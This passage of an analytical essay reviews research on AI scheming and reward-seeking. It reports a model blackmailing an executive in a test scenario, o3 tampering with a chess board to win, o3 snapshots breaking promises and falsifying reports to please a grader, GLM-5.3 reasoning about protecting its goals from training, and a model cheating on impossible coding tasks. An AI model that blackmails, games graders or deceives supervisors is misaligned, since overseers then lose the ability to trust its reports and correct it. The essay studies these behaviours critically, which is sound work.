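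Critics also object to treating a role the model plays as its character. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly isn't likely to shoot anyone after the show, and a language model can play many roles. The designers of the blackmail scenario acknowledged in supplementary material that it put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of meeting the goal. So the rate of blackmail in the scenario is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

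This is a good argument against treating 96% as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a model connected to a real email account sends real emails even if it is playing a part. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. These comments may not reveal what drove its behaviour, and the researchers didn't assign the two beliefs at random. But the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the model misbehaved only because it recognised that the scenario was staged.

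Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out AI scheming, and they accept one of the results they examine. When researchers asked o3 to play chess against Stockfish, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this finding, though they criticise the study for also counting surprising moves as possible cheating, since a surprising move may just be a bad one.

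The chess result is an example of what broad capability adds, because o3's knowledge extended beyond chess to the computer that stored the position. The researchers gave o3 the goal of winning, but not the idea of changing the board to do it. Changing the board is an effective way to get a win recorded, so no human-like motive is needed to explain why o3 did it.

### Doing what the grader wants

A model that cheats to get a win recorded may have learned to aim for the recorded win. In training, a *grader*, which can be a person or a program, scores the model's work. A model that tries to please the grader will behave the same as one that tries to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a way to tell the two apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues,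 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

The researchers trained the grader's preference into the model using thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. They didn't put it in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly. Each experiment used two copies of a model. One learned, for instance, that the grader favoured single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders wanted double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader and the leaders wanted but not how any AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy switched to the style its documents said the grader liked, both were following the grader.

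To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, each to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target in most comparisons. It failed mainly on the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then examined four snapshots of o3, taken at different points in a training run meant to increase its abilities, before any safety training. On average across fourteen sets of programming tasks, later snapshots favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or even European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

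Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then got a programming task it could complete only by breaking that promise. In each case, the model had learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

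| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by nearly 70. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators.

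This experiment meets many of the demands in *Lessons from a Chimp*. It starts from a hypothesis, pairs each condition with its opposite, and uses a prompt that doesn't tell the model to care about the grader. The researchers planted the beliefs, but the tendency to follow the grader had developed during training. OpenAI had rewarded high scores, which helps explain the tendency, but nobody had asked the model to prefer the grader to the company's own leaders.

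This behavior doesn't need a human-like explanation either, although some of the model's written reasoning sounds like a student guessing what an examiner wants. In one run, o3 wrote out the question of whether the grader would mark an honest refusal as a pass, answered that it wouldn't, and described what it was about to do as "explicit deception". A system that has learned to predict what scores well, and to do it, would behave this way even if it felt none of a student's anxiety.

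The late snapshot's 9% is also somewhat reassuring, because the model mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Developers can control a reward-seeker as long as they can grade what matters. It becomes dangerous when nobody can check its work well, or when it becomes able to interfere with the grading. The experiment can't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also used versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, so it doesn't measure how the public version behaves.

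Results from other models give some support. Højmark and colleagues tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For a similar pair of Kimi K2.5 models, the figures were only 15 and 2. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one attempt by a participant in a training course, so it doesn't overturn the larger study, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning won't always produce a reward-seeker.

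Reward-seeking might also connect the study of incoherent errors to the classic argument. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly directed at performing well in training and evaluations. A model that reliably pursued high scores at the expense of good work would be making a consistent error, like the machine that always pours 503 ml.

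In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts of routine tests in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about its own training. It reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more common later. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting the goals its developers intended, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues would rightly call a few striking transcripts anecdotal, but they are a rare example of a real system reasoning about preserving its goals.

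### Could varied training create a motive?

If reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward, the kind of training may matter as much as the amount. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

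Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice tasks. If they come in 10 kinds, it gets 1,000 chances to learn a trick suited to each kind. If they come in 1,000 kinds, it gets only 10. But reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, could help on all 10,000 tasks in either case, so its advantage over the specialized tricks grows with the variety of tasks. *Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a simplified mathematical model, where enough variety in training lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

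If the prediction is right, breadth of capability and motive are connected, although people usually treat them as separate. Developers produce breadth largely through varied training, so the process that makes a system general would also push it towards a particular motive. The system's goals would then be neither random nor simply copied from people.

But doing what the user wants also works everywhere, provided that graders reward it, so variety alone doesn't favour pleasing the grader over being helpful. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders are faulty, because a model that exploits a faulty grader scores higher than one that does the job properly. The prediction about motives therefore depends on how many graders are faulty, and developers can reduce that number. Van der Weij and colleagues report that they have tested their framework on real training runs, but nobody has yet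 shown that variety made a commercial model seek reward.

### Minsky's machine and the real proof

Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the planet into computers in order to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real AI system that worked on the same problem. It quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result was 17 million lines of Lean. As far as anyone has reported, Claude never tried to acquire the planet's resources, and it had no use for them once the proof was finished.

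The proof shows that a system can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics without being an unbounded optimiser. Claude must have kept working towards a distant result through many obstacles, so it wanted the proof in the behavioural sense, but it stayed within the job. This is evidence against the idea that superhuman ability at a hard task automatically brings a willingness to do anything to finish it. Claude's success also fits Karnofsky and Drexler's hope that people could get extraordinary results from a system with a limited task, although Claude worked more like an agent than like Karnofsky's tool.

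Minsky's imagined machine cared only about solving the Riemann hypothesis and was able to take over the world, while Claude had learned a whole character and had no such power. People also gave Claude the computing power it needed, so even a system that cared only about the hypothesis might have gained little by taking control.

It was also unusually easy to tell when the problem was solved. Very little doubt remains once Lean accepts a proof, whereas the machine that had to make exactly a million paperclips could always count them again to be more certain. People still wanted further assurance about the Riemann proof, and got it by running independent checks on ordinary computers.

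The Lean proof is also a poor test of motive, because Lean accepts only valid proofs. A model motivated by mathematics and one motivated only by satisfying the checker would both have had to prove the theorem. Højmark and colleagues had to put the grader in conflict with everyone else because success alone can't distinguish such models.

Testing a system on a problem it can't solve with the resources it has would be more informative, because Minsky's machine becomes dangerous only when it needs more than people have given it. The closest existing evidence comes from impossible programming tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated, though more computing power wouldn't have helped it solve them.
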